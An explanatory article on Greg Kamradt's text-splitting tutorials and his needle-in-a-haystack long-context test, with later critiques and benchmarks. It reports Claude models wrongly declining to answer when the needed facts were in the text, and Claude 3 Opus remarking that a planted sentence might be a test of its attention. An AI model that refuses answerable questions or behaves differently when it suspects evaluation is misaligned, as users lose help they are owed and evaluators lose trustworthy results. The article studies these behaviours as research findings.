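# Greg Kamradt's videos, long-context test and work at ARC Prize

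## Who Greg Kamradt is and how his tutorials teach document splitting

Greg Kamradt teaches software developers to build with language models and is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes benchmarks for artificial intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems. A conference biography, AI Engineer's *Greg Kamradt*, lists his earlier business jobs in finance at NetApp, in strategy and predictive analytics at Salesforce, and then in operations and product at Digits, an accounting company that uses AI. He later founded Leverage, a studio for AI products and education.

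Developers know Kamradt mostly from YouTube. He first called his channel Data Independent, and the description of KNN's podcast interview *What is Langchain and Why Will it Change the World?* introduces him under that name. The core of the channel was a series on LangChain, a software library for building applications around language models. An early version of LangChain's *docs* credits the series to Data Independent, and a later one credits the same videos to "Greg Kamradt (Data Indy)". Judging by their titles, the videos include a quickstart guide and lessons on asking questions of one's own private files, working around OpenAI's token limit and questioning a 300-page book. MLOps Community's June 2025 biography, *Greg Kamradt* (2025), describes an audience ranging from experienced builders to "ambitious indie hackers" and says the book video has more than 115,000 views. Y Combinator says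 the channel has 66,000 subscribers. Kamradt also works with companies on product launches and funding rounds, which is relevant when a tutorial features a named product.

In November 2023 Kamradt published the "needle in a haystack" test, which measures whether a model can report one fact hidden in a long text. His tutorial on text splitting dates from about the same time, since files in its notebook are dated 21 December 2023. ARC Prize opened in June 2024 as a million-dollar competition, which he co-led, and became a foundation in January 2025 with him as president.

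### Why documents need splitting

A language model reads text in tokens, units of about four characters of English. Its context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. Kamradt begins *Text Splitting* with a complaint familiar to anyone who has pasted a document into ChatGPT and learned that it was too long.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. AWS's *Chunking strategies for RAG applications* describes the steps. The software divides the documents into pieces, converts each piece into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and stores the embeddings. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and retrieves the pieces with the nearest embeddings.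 Dividing the documents is called chunking or text splitting, and Kamradt uses the two terms interchangeably.

Context windows have grown a great deal since then, and many documents now fit in them whole. Chroma, which sells a database for this kind of retrieval, argues that filling the window is still wasteful, because the model must process every token when only a few are relevant, and that the rest can distract it.

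### From character counts to document formats

Kamradt calls his five levels an unofficial list, made for fun and teaching. The full notebook demonstrates each level in code and also circulates in Chinese as *文本分割的五个层次*.

The first level splits text after a fixed number of characters. In Kamradt's example the number is 35, and a cut falls inside the word "chunk", leaving "ch" at the end of one piece and "unk" at the start of the next. The rule is simple but ignores the text's structure. Adding an overlap, so that each piece repeats the last few characters of the one before, makes a cut less likely to break up an idea but means storing some text twice. Kamradt uses this level to teach the concepts and advises against it for real applications.

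Recursive splitting, the second level, works through a list of separators in order. The splitter first cuts at blank lines, which usually mark paragraphs. If a piece is still too long, it cuts at single line breaks, then at spaces, then between individual characters. On three paragraphs by the essayist Paul Graham, a limit of 65 characters produced 16 pieces, while a limit of 450 left the paragraphs intact. Kamradt recommends this splitter to anyone unsure where to start. Its results still depend on a length limit that the user has to guess. He also wondered in passing why LangChain's list of separators has no full stop. Chroma later found that the default list often produced very short pieces, and added the full stop, question mark and exclamation mark before running its own tests.

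Kamradt built ChunkViz, a website that shows in colour where a splitter would cut a text, to make these two levels visible. The programmer Willison (2024) wrote in *ChunkViz* that the site gave him "a solid mental model" of recursive splitting, and LangChain's *Text splitters* refers readers to it.

At the third level, the separators depend on the file type. Kamradt splits Markdown at headings and Python code at classes and functions, so a section or function tends to stay in one piece. Cutting a PDF table by character count scrambles it, so he extracts each table as HTML and suggests embedding a summary of it. For images, he has a model write a description and embeds that. This approach requires separate rules for every format and some hand-tuning. Kamradt admits that he adjusted the chunk size until his Python example came out clean, and his Markdown example leaves one chunk containing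 only the word "there".

### Semantic splitting

All three of these levels go by characters and layout. The fourth uses meaning. Kamradt's hypothesis was that neighbouring passages with similar embeddings belong together. He tried clustering the sentences first, found the tuning slow and the results unsatisfying, and settled on a walk through the text:

1. Split the text into sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks.
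2. Join each sentence to the one before it and the one after it, making a window of three.
3. Compute an embedding for each window.
4. Measure the cosine distance between each window and the next, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is zero when they point the same way and grows as they diverge.
5. Cut wherever the distance lies above the 95th percentile of all the distances in that document.

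Kamradt uses windows because embeddings of single sentences gave too noisy a signal. Two successive windows share two of their three sentences, so the distance between them reflects the sentence that drops out and the one that comes in. His test essay, also by Graham, has 317 sentences and therefore 316 distances. Splitting at the 16 distances above the 95th percentile produces 17 chunks, averaging about 19 sentences each.

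A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Take six sentences, with distances of 0.03, 0.05, 0.21, 0.04 and 0.12 between successive windows. By the usual interpolation the 95th percentile of these five numbers is 0.192. Only the third distance exceeds it, so the cut falls after the third sentence and the result is two chunks of three sentences. Lower the threshold to the 70th percentile, which is 0.106, and the fifth distance counts as well: now there are three chunks, and the last is a single sentence. (The notebook's commentary places its first cut one sentence too early; the code puts it in the right place.)

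In a passage that stays on one subject, the distances might instead be 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05. The 95th percentile is then 0.048, so the method cuts at 0.05. Because the threshold is relative to the document, there is nearly always a cut somewhere, and in a long text about one gap in twenty becomes a boundary whether or not the topic changes there. The user also cannot set chunk length directly. Kamradt presented his work as an exploration of an immature method and suggested running the recursive splitter over any chunk that came out too long. The method also requires an embedding for every sentence in the document before the real indexing begins.

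Others quickly adopted the method. LangChain's *How to split text based on semantic similarity* introduces a ready-made version with the words "All credit to him", and *Semantic Chunker*, from the rival library LlamaIndex, credits Kamradt's video with proposing the idea. LangChain added other ways to set the threshold, and the choice greatly affects the number of chunks. On one State of the Union address, the percentile rule produced 26 chunks, while a rule based on standard deviations produced 4.

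### Splitting by a model

For the fifth level, Kamradt asked how a person would split a document and had a language model imitate that process. GPT-4 first rewrites the text as propositions, short statements that make sense on their own. The sentence "They meant well, but this is rarely true" is useless out of context, so GPT-4 replaces "they" with the teachers and coaches it refers to. The model then takes the propositions one at a time and either adds each to an existing chunk or starts a new one.

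Kamradt got 26 propositions from the first five paragraphs of a Graham essay, and the model sorted them into five chunks. One holds 18 propositions on the essay's main idea. Another holds only the statement that teachers and coaches meant well, which is hard to imagine anyone searching for. This level of splitting can group related statements even when the author scattered them, but it loses the author's own wording. Kamradt calls it slow and expensive, an experiment for people who believe the price of tokens will fall towards zero.

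A bonus level covers searching a different text from the one given to the model. The software can search summaries, or questions that a passage would answer, and then give the model the original passage.

### How semantic splitting did in tests

Kamradt published no comparison of the five levels. He wrote that success depends on the domain and that a test he chose might not suit the reader's data. He invited collaborators to work on a rigorous evaluation, and told readers to judge any splitter by whether it leaves their data in "a format where it can be retrieved for value later".

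In 2024, Chroma ran an early comparison of text splitters, including one named after Kamradt. It used five collections of text, totaling about 328,000 tokens, and had a language model write 472 questions, each with the exact excerpts that answer it. The system retrieved five chunks for each question. Recall is the share of relevant tokens that appeared in those chunks, and precision is the share of retrieved tokens that were relevant.

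| Splitter | Mean chunk (tokens) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamradt's, default settings | 660 | 83.6 | 1.5 |
| Kamradt's, with Chroma's length control | 397 | 87.1 | 2.1 |
| Recursive, limit 800, overlapping | 661 | 85.4 | 1.5 |
| Recursive, limit 200 | 137 | 88.1 | 7.0 |
| Chroma's clustering method, limit 400 | 182 | 91.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o choosing the cuts | 240 | 91.9 | 3.9 |

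Kamradt's default configuration had the lowest recall of the 13 in Chroma's main results, probably in large part because of its chunk length. Recursive splitting with chunks of the same average size did about as well, given that variation between questions leaves each average with a standard error of around 1.5 points. The comparison with short recursive chunks is more damaging, because they retrieved slightly more of the relevant text and gave the model about a fifth as much to read. Chroma has a commercial interest in retrieval and designed the two methods with the highest recall, but the recursive splitter is LangChain's.

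*Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?* (Qu, Bao and Tu, 2024) shows more clearly where the method helps. It reports tests of a similar method that compares single sentences, without Kamradt's windows. On one collection of artificial documents, made by stitching short unrelated texts together, the semantic splitter scored 81.9 against 69.5 for fixed-size pieces. On all four collections of natural documents, fixed-size pieces won by one to four points. The mechanism would lead one to expect this, because stitched documents have real breaks between subjects and an essay on one subject mostly does not.

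*Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the semantic method. It cites Kamradt and uses his 95th-percentile threshold. Averaged across six search collections, splitting at paragraphs beat the semantic method with all four embedding models, for example by 0.495 to 0.473 on a ranking score from 0 to 1. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Qu and colleagues had found most documents in that family of collections too short for splitting to matter. The paper also tested whole books, where splitting matters a good deal. Paragraphs won again with all four models, narrowly with one and by 0.466 to 0.319 with another.

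In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*, Taiwo and Yusoff (2026) compared ways of splitting 60 company documents. Semantic splitting gave the worst top-ranked results, and splitting at headings gave the best. Their semantic splitter produced 10,685 chunks, against 911 for headings. Judging by their fixed-size figures, the semantic chunks averaged about 145 characters, roughly a sentence. They report a percentile threshold of 0.8. On LangChain's scale, where the default is 95, that would split the text at almost every gap between sentences. The poor result may be due more to that setting than to Kamradt's method.

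Some evidence favors semantic splitting. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* reports that, on a heavily formatted anesthesia textbook, retrieval succeeded for all ten questions with semantic splitting and for eight with recursive splitting, which produced clipped phrases and scraps of page headers. Ten questions is a very small sample. Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a different semantic splitter on 11 collections. It put a relevant chunk among the top five results 89.4% of the time, compared with 87.7% for fixed-size pieces, but took up to 12 minutes per collection, while fixed-size splitting took under a second. The researchers did not consider gains of that size meaningful.

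For a developer choosing today, splitting by paragraph or recursively is the sensible default, and the semantic method is worth trying on files that run unrelated subjects together without headings. The fifth level is expensive, but a similar method has performed well. None of these comparisons tested Kamradt's own version, but Zhou and colleagues included LumberChunker, which asks a language model to mark where the topic shifts, and it beat every other method at finding passages inside a book. It can be slow, though. When Śmigielski and colleagues tried it with a small open model, it had not finished after 48 hours on seven of their 11 collections.

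## How to run the needle-in-a-haystack test, and what the first runs found

A developer could skip chunking if the model could read the whole document and find the relevant sentence itself. This began to look practical in November 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which could read 128,000 tokens, 16 times as many as the GPT-4 model then in ChatGPT. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 soon followed with 200,000. But that July, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Samaya AI had found that models use the beginning and end of a long text better than its middle. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, their work inspired Kamradt to look for the same weakness in GPT-4 Turbo.

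### From essays to a coloured grid

The code that Kamradt (2023) published as *Needle In A Haystack* automates the following procedure:

1. Join essays by Paul Graham into one long text, the haystack, and trim it to a chosen length.
2. At a chosen document depth, insert the needle, a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco.
3. Give the model the text and ask for the best thing to do in San Francisco.
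4. Have a second model grade the answer.
5. Repeat for every combination of length and depth.
6. Put the scores in a grid, with lengths across and depths down, and colour each cell from red (0%) to green (100%).

Volcengine's *压力测试LLMs*, a Chinese walkthrough of the later packaged code, reproduces the code's prompts. The model first gets an instruction to keep its response "short and direct", then the essays, then the question, with an instruction not to give information from outside the document. The grader gets the question, the model's answer and a reference answer. It gives 10 to a completely accurate answer, 7 to one with minor omissions, 5 to one that is moderately relevant but inaccurate, 3 to one with minor relevance and 1 to one unrelated to the reference.

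In a test with a 64,000-token text and the needle at 25% depth, the code reserves 200 tokens for the instructions and the answer, leaving 63,800. The needle takes up about 25 of those, with about 15,900 tokens of Graham's essays before it and 47,800 after. If 128,000 tokens make a 300-page book, the model has to find one sentence on about page 38 of 150. An answer that mentions the sandwich, the park and the sunny day scores 10 and turns the cell green, while an answer that the essays make no such recommendation scores 1 and turns it red. The score is the same whether the model missed the sentence or found it but didn't rely on it.

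### GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1

Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, give the settings and results of both runs.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of run | 8 November 2023 | 21 November 2023 |
| Text lengths | 15, from 1K to 128K tokens | 35, from 1K to 200K tokens |
| Depths | 15, about 7 points apart | 35, along an S-shaped curve |
| Cells in the grid | 225 | 1,225 |
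| Main finding | Recall weakened in long texts when the needle lay 10% to 50% of the way down | Accuracy fell progressively as texts grew longer |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% in 198 of the 225 cells in its grid. Of the other 27, seven scored zero and the rest scored between 40% and 85%. Scores began to drop above about 73,000 tokens, but the model found a needle placed at the very top of the text at every length.

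Kamradt tested the larger lengths twice, which probably explains why most of the intermediate cells read 55% or 65%. On the packaged code's scale, a 10 and a 1 average 5.5, and a 10 and a 3 average 6.5, so the model seems to have answered perfectly once and failed once with the same text. The zeros do not fit a scale that starts at 1, so he may have scored this run a little differently. Two attempts are weak evidence about any single cell, and The Decoder cautioned that the results were not statistically significant. The failures fell mostly in one region of the grid, which is better evidence than the score of any one cell.

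Anthropic then offered Kamradt early access to Claude 2.1, as he wrote in a post that DailyAI reprinted, and he repeated the test with much worse results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*, accuracy began to decline at about 24,000 tokens and dropped sharply above about 90,000. Claude still found needles at the very top and bottom almost every time. *The Needle In a Haystack Test* (Dhinakaran and Jolley, 2024) gives its overall accuracy as 27%. Chroma notes that newer models score almost perfectly.

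The Claude run cost about $1,000 in API calls, and Anthropic offered credits towards it, according to *Anthropic Claude 2.1 LLM turbocharges performance, offers beta tool use*. That is about 80 cents for each of the 1,225 cells, whose texts averaged about 100,000 tokens. Few people would run a full grid ten times at that price, although the test needs repeats more than anything else.

### Why the second run used a curve

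The GPT-4 Turbo test used evenly spaced depths. The model always found a needle at 0%, but in long texts it began to miss at the next depth, about 7%, and the results could not show where between the two the change came. The S-shaped curve puts many more tests near the two ends, where a model's recall might change quickly.

The 35 depths on Kamradt's slide fit a logistic function:

depth = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.1(x − 50)))

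Here x runs from 0 to 100 in 34 equal steps. The formula would put the first and last depths at 0.7% and 99.3%, but the slide has exactly 0% and 100%. The next depths after 0% are 0.89%, 1.19% and 1.60%, while those around the middle are 42.7%, 50% and 57.3%. The largest gap is 7.3 points, almost the same as in the first run, so Kamradt gained detail at the ends with almost no loss in the middle.

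The curve puts 20 of the 35 depths in the top or bottom tenth of the text, so a plain average over the grid takes more than half its weight from a fifth of the document. If the 27% is such an average, it is not the chance that Claude would find a fact placed at random.

### What else moves the score

The needle and the filler text matter because a model can treat an irrelevant sentence as noise, as Durner objected in *Claude 2.1* soon after the run. Ignoring a stray remark about sandwiches could be useful in a model that summarises documents, but unhelpful in one that has to find facts in a mix of retrieved passages. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Hidden in the Haystack*, that shorter needles are harder for models to find, and Kamradt's is a single sentence.

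The question's wording can make the test harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Anthropic gave the question as "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?", while the needle concerns the *best* thing. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims* points out that the best thing to do is not always fun, so a model that takes the question literally has some grounds for replying that the text gives no answer. The question in Kamradt's packaged code uses "best thing", which removes the mismatch.

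The software that passes the text to the model can matter even more. In *Stress-Testing Long Context LLMs with a Recall Task*, LlamaIndex hid a sentence about a man named Jerry and his favourite snack in Uber's annual report. The report was 291,000 tokens long, too long for either model tested, so LlamaIndex's software passed it on in parts. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded at 8 of 11 depths when it revised one running answer from part to part, but at only 2 when the software merged separate answers. In two of the failures under the first method, the model answered "Repeat the original answer", which looks like a muddled response to the software's instructions rather than a lapse of recall. Claude 2, the predecessor of Claude 2.1, succeeded only when the needle was at the very end. It may have found the snack at other depths and then dropped it from its answer when later parts didn't mention Jerry.

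Choices like these can reverse a ranking. In a comment on DEV Community, Maxim Saplin noted that another comparison had Claude at almost 100% recall up to 96,000 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo only up to 16,000. Kamradt's tests had ranked GPT-4 Turbo above Claude.

Comparing the two companies' models by token count introduces a smaller error. OpenAI and Anthropic divide text into tokens differently, and Durner found in a quick check on an English legal text that Anthropic's method produced about 12% more tokens. By that figure, the 73,000 tokens at which GPT-4 Turbo began to weaken would be about 82,000 of Claude's. In *Needle Threading*, Roberts and colleagues also warn against comparing such counts directly. The correction is far too small to close the gap between the two models here.

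### When the grader is wrong

Owen Parsons rebuilt the test for Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Safety Institute. The grading went wrong, although Parsons writes in *Lessons from Implementing the 'Needle in a Haystack' Benchmark* that such a simple test should in theory be less brittle than most.

Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)* reports runs on a small and a medium model from the French company Mistral, using texts of 2,000 to 27,000 tokens. Each cell was repeated ten times for the small model and five for the medium one. The medium model scored lower, which surprised Parsons. However, each model graded its own answers. In one needle, a fictional "Virtual Rocket Band" was the first to perform on the Moon. The medium model answered correctly, then marked its answer as unrelated to the reference because no band has ever played there. It made this kind of mistake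 more often than the small model, so its lower score may reflect worse grading as much as worse recall.

To estimate how often the grading was wrong, Parsons searched the medium model's grading comments for the word "unrelated" and found it in 10% to 20% of them at most depths. That probably overstates the errors, because the scoring instructions use the same word for the lowest grade, so a comment explaining a justified 1 would often contain it too.

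The word appeared most often when the needle was at the end of the text. The grader isn't given the text or the needle's position, but Parsons read the answers and found the link. When the needle was at the end, the model often named the right band and then added that the sentence was a joke or had nothing to do with the rest. The grader apparently marked the answer down for that addition, so a dip could appear at the bottom of the grid even though the model had found the needle.

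Parsons's repeats also showed that the cells with poor averages varied most from run to run. In a grid with one attempt per cell, some red cells could have come out green on another run, and some green cells red.

Dhinakaran and Jolley used a simpler needle that didn't need a model grader. They hid a random number, changed it for every test, and had software search the answer for it. This also cut the testing time from three days to two hours. Their grids for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 looked much like Kamradt's, with most failures occurring when the text was long and the needle was near the beginning. So Kamradt's San Francisco sentence and model grader cannot fully explain his results, although the two needles were equally out of place among the essays.

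Kamradt himself warned that changing the prompt, the question or the background text can change the result, according to Bito's *Claude 2.1 (200K Context Window) Benchmarks*. He advised developers to compare several prompts and never to assume that a model will retrieve a fact. For a more rigorous test, he suggested key-value retrieval, in which a model looks up the value paired with a given label. He also said Anthropic's part in the run was purely logistical.

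### Anthropic's one-line prompt

Anthropic responded in December 2023 by testing a change to the prompt. *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (Willison, 2023) reports that its researchers began Claude's answer with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and let the model continue. Accuracy on the original test rose from 27% to 98%. A language model extends the text it already has, and the most likely continuation of that line is a quotation. Without the line, Claude often began by judging whether the document answered the question, and concluded that it did not.

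The company attributed this behaviour to training Claude 2.1 to make fewer inaccurate statements, partly by not answering when a document gives too little support for an answer. AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* quotes Anthropic as saying it believes such training made the model less likely to answer from "an out of place sentence embedded in a broader context". The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes how the company's researchers also put a line declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text, and Claude would not acknowledge the holiday when asked. Claude had much less trouble with sentences that belonged to the document, though the line added to the prompt improved those results too.

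flyingpenguin accused Anthropic of moving the goalposts, since quoting the most relevant sentence is an easier task than answering the question. It is easier, but it is also closer to what Kamradt set out to measure. If Claude can quote the sentence from a text of 200,000 tokens, the sentence was available to it, and most of the original failures were not failures to find. To that extent the reply succeeds. It also confirms that the 27% combined two things, whether the model could locate a sentence and whether it would then answer from it.

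Anthropic's explanation is incomplete, because Claude answered correctly in short texts, where the needle was just as irrelevant to Graham's subject. In longer texts, the model was either less able to find the needle or less likely to use it after finding it, and Anthropic's explanation covers only the second possibility. The added line also helped less when Dhinakaran and Jolley tried it in their own version of the test, where Claude's misses fell by just over half, from 165 to 74.

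The original result still largely applied to users, since someone who asked Claude 2.1 an ordinary question about a long file did not know to begin the answer for it, and got the refusal. The line also assumes that the text contains the answer. Every document in the original test contained the needle, so always quoting something could only raise a model's score. In a file without the answer, the line might push the model to offer an irrelevant sentence, the kind of error that Anthropic had trained it to avoid. A fair trial of the line would therefore include texts with no needle and count how often Claude still correctly reported that the answer was missing.

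## What a perfect needle score does and does not show

Anthropic kept its extra line when it adopted the needle test for its next models, the Claude 3 family, in March 2024. Its researchers also addressed some of the weaknesses in Kamradt's version. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card*, they drew each needle and its question at random from 30 pairs, so the result no longer depended on one sentence about San Francisco. They added a second haystack of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. They also ran 20 variations with different background text at every combination of length and position, whereas Kamradt had made one or two attempts at each.

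Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gave results on the same test for a newer model in June. Together the two documents contain these scores:

| Model | Average recall (%) | Recall at 200K tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 94.5 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.9 | 91.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4 | 91.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The results in the table are not comparable with Kamradt's because every prompt includes Anthropic's extra line. They show how well each model can find a sentence, but not whether it would have answered an ordinary question from that sentence.

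The scores in the last two rows are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one model from another, which researchers call saturation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in Anthropic's internal coding evaluation and Claude 3 Opus solved 38%, yet their average needle scores differ by 0.3 points. By the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic was running the test to "confirm" the model's retrieval abilities.

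Google had reached a similarly high score with much longer texts. In February 2024, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Our next-generation model* that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle 99% of the time in up to a million tokens, about eight times the length that GPT-4 Turbo could read. *The AI detective* (Wong, 2024) gives a figure above 99.7% for text, audio and video. In the video version, Google's researchers put a secret word into random frames of a ten-and-a-half-hour recording.

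### A sentence that stands out

One of Anthropic's needles was a sentence saying that the International Pizza Connoisseurs Association had judged figs, prosciutto and goat cheese the most delicious combination of pizza toppings. Claude 3 Opus quoted the sentence correctly. It added that the other documents were about programming languages, startups and finding work you love, and that somebody might have inserted the pizza "fact" as a joke "or to test if I was paying attention".

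Alex Albert of Anthropic described the episode in a post that VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* reprinted. Albert had never seen a language model do this, and wrote that Opus "seemed to suspect that we were running an eval on it". The remark can be explained without any special self-knowledge, since a sentence about pizza is plainly out of place among essays on startups. The Mistral model in Parsons's runs also called its needle a joke. This is a problem for the test because a model might notice the needle for its oddness, while the important sentence in a real document seldom stands out that way.

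*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) presents a benchmark built from pairs of closely matched statements about books, written by people who had read the books. It argues that a needle unrelated to the surrounding text is easier to retrieve, that a single sentence limits how much evidence the model has to use, and that the task is too artificial to be a good proxy for real work.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested the claim about unrelated needles as part of a study of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers wrote some needles about writing advice, a common subject in Graham's essays, and others about search software, a common subject in a collection of research papers. They hid both kinds in both collections, testing each combination at eight text lengths and eleven needle positions. Models found the unrelated needles more easily in the essays, as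 the critics expected, but the needle's subject made hardly any difference in the research papers. Chroma considers two subjects too few for a general conclusion.

When Chroma's researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order, all 18 models did better on average than with the original text. Chroma did not expect this and does not explain why it happened. The result suggests that Kamradt's use of intact essays made his test harder than shuffled sentences would have.

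Sentences that resemble the needle have a clearer effect. Graham's essays contain little that a model could mistake for a recommendation about San Francisco, but a company's files may contain five versions of the same policy. Chroma simulated this problem with a needle that gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, which was to write every week. It then added as many as four distractors, such as a college professor's tip to write every day and a tip from the classmate that the writer no longer believed in. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often.

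### When the question and the needle share words

A perfect score may require little more than matching words, because the question repeats words from Kamradt's needle. A word processor's search for "best thing to do in San Francisco" would find the needle.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a needle test that removes most of this help. In one example, the needle is a sentence about a character named Yuki who lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. If the question were who has been to Finland, the model would also have to know that Helsinki is in Finland.

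GPT-4o scored 99.3% on these questions in short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. A control experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, is more informative because it holds the length fixed. At 32,000 tokens, the model scored 98.5% when the question and the needle shared words. Without shared words, it scored 56.2% on questions with one link and 25.9% on questions with two. A developer who saw only the 98.5% score would have concluded that Llama handles texts of this length almost perfectly.

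Chroma objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs depend on outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests knowledge as well as retrieval. GPT-4o answered nearly all the questions correctly in short texts, so missing knowledge cannot explain its decline in longer ones. But using that knowledge may also become harder as the text grows, and NoLiMa's design cannot separate this effect from the difficulty of finding the needle.

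Chroma's own experiment comes closer to separating them. Its researchers wrote eight needles that all answer the same question, some in nearly the question's words and others more loosely. They measured how close each needle was to the question by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, averaged over five embedding models. For the essays, it ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. In short texts, the better models did well even with the loosely worded needles. As the text grew, performance fell faster for those needles than for the close matches. Only the amount of irrelevant text changed, so the decline comes from length.

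Needle position made no notable difference in this experiment. The models got worse as the text grew, but they did not show the weakness in the middle of long texts that had prompted Kamradt to build his grid. On a grid of lengths and depths, scores would fall from left to right, with no red patch at any particular depth.

### Several facts, and chains of facts

Many questions about a long document depend on several passages. Google tried this in February 2024: *The One and a Half Gemini* quotes Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, on a "generalized version" in which the model must retrieve 100 different needles. According to Wong, Gemini 1.5 Pro recalled 60% of multiple needles in a million tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo about 50% of 100 needles at its limit of 128,000. (Wong also gives Gemini more than 99.7% on the 100-needle task. That contradicts the 60% and appears to be the one-needle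 score repeated by mistake.)

If finding one needle had no effect on finding the others, a model with a 99% chance of finding each would still recall about 99 of the 100. The drop from 99% to 60% means that asking for many facts at once made each one harder to find.

Needle Threading tests a different demand, in which each fact leads to the next and the model must follow the chain to its end. Roberts and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

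| Model | 1.2K tokens | 10K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.3 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 13.3 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 30.0 | 16.1 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.8 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.7% on the needle test at 200,000 tokens but failed the other test almost completely. The ranking also changes with text length. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the weakest of the three models on short texts but by far the strongest at 128,000 tokens.

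Small errors compound over a chain, so these numbers are lower than a model's accuracy on each link. A model that gets each link right 90% of the time completes a chain of ten links only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Chain accuracy and the needle score, which measures finding a single fact, therefore cannot be used to predict each other.

### Finding a fact and reasoning with it

*RULER* (Hsieh et al., 2024) compared the ordinary needle test with harder tasks across 17 models and lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The harder tasks were tracing a chain of references, gathering information from across the text, and answering questions. The models scored perfectly on the needle test, but almost all of them got worse at the other tasks as the text grew. At large lengths, they were misled by distractors, copied passages from the text, or answered from what they had learned in training instead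 of from the document.

The Ancestral Trace Challenge in *NeedleBench* (Li, 2024) removes the filler. Relevant statements run through the entire text, so the model can skip almost nothing. *NeedleBench* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, which were trained to reason at length and are strong in mathematics, did poorly on this task even when the text was fairly short.

That last detail weakens NeedleBench as evidence about long texts. Modarressi and colleagues point out that the ancestry task is too hard even at short lengths, and if a model already fails there, its failure at greater lengths is weak evidence about the effect of length. The results do support the narrower claim that a model's ability to find one sentence doesn't show whether it can combine many.

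Chroma avoided the problem by asking each model the same 306 questions twice. The questions, from the LongMemEval benchmark, were about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Each model answered once with the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. The questions required the same reasoning both times, so the lower scores with the full history came from having to pick out the relevant parts first.

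Claude models showed the widest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. Claude 2.1 behaved much the same way in Kamradt's run a year and a half earlier. The result also suggests that recall, which Kamradt set out to measure, was still a weakness in 2025, even though his particular needle had become too easy to reveal it.

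### What the laboratories said, and the tests they added

Most of this criticism came from academic researchers and from Chroma, whose retrieval business benefits when long context windows look unreliable. After describing the pizza reply in its Claude 3 card, Anthropic also warned that, as models improve, the "contrived nature of this particular task could potentially become a limitation", but it ran the test again three months later.

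When Google announced Gemini 1.5, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the company was "continuously developing new evaluations and benchmarks" because a context window of that size was new. Google did not criticise the test in the announcement, but researchers including Kiran Vodrahalli of Google DeepMind were more direct later that year, when they subtitled their benchmark Michelangelo "Long Context Evaluations Beyond Haystacks".

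One task in this line of work is multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR. The model reads a long conversation with several similar requests, say four for a poem about rain, and must reproduce the reply to the third. Matching words is not enough, because all four requests match. Wong reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro was 75% accurate at a million tokens. OpenAI published its own MRCR dataset in 2025, which extends Kamradt's format. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) lists the dataset as "Long context multiple needle in a haystack benchmark".

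OpenAI's GraphWalks, also from 2025, replaces the needle format with a list of links between nodes labelled with strings of random-looking characters. The model must explore the network outward from a given node, a procedure known as breadth-first search. Any line may matter, and the model has to follow the earlier links to find out which ones do. Chroma notes that a longer text means a larger network, so a lower score at greater length may reflect the harder problem as much as the extra length.

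### What the needle test is still good for

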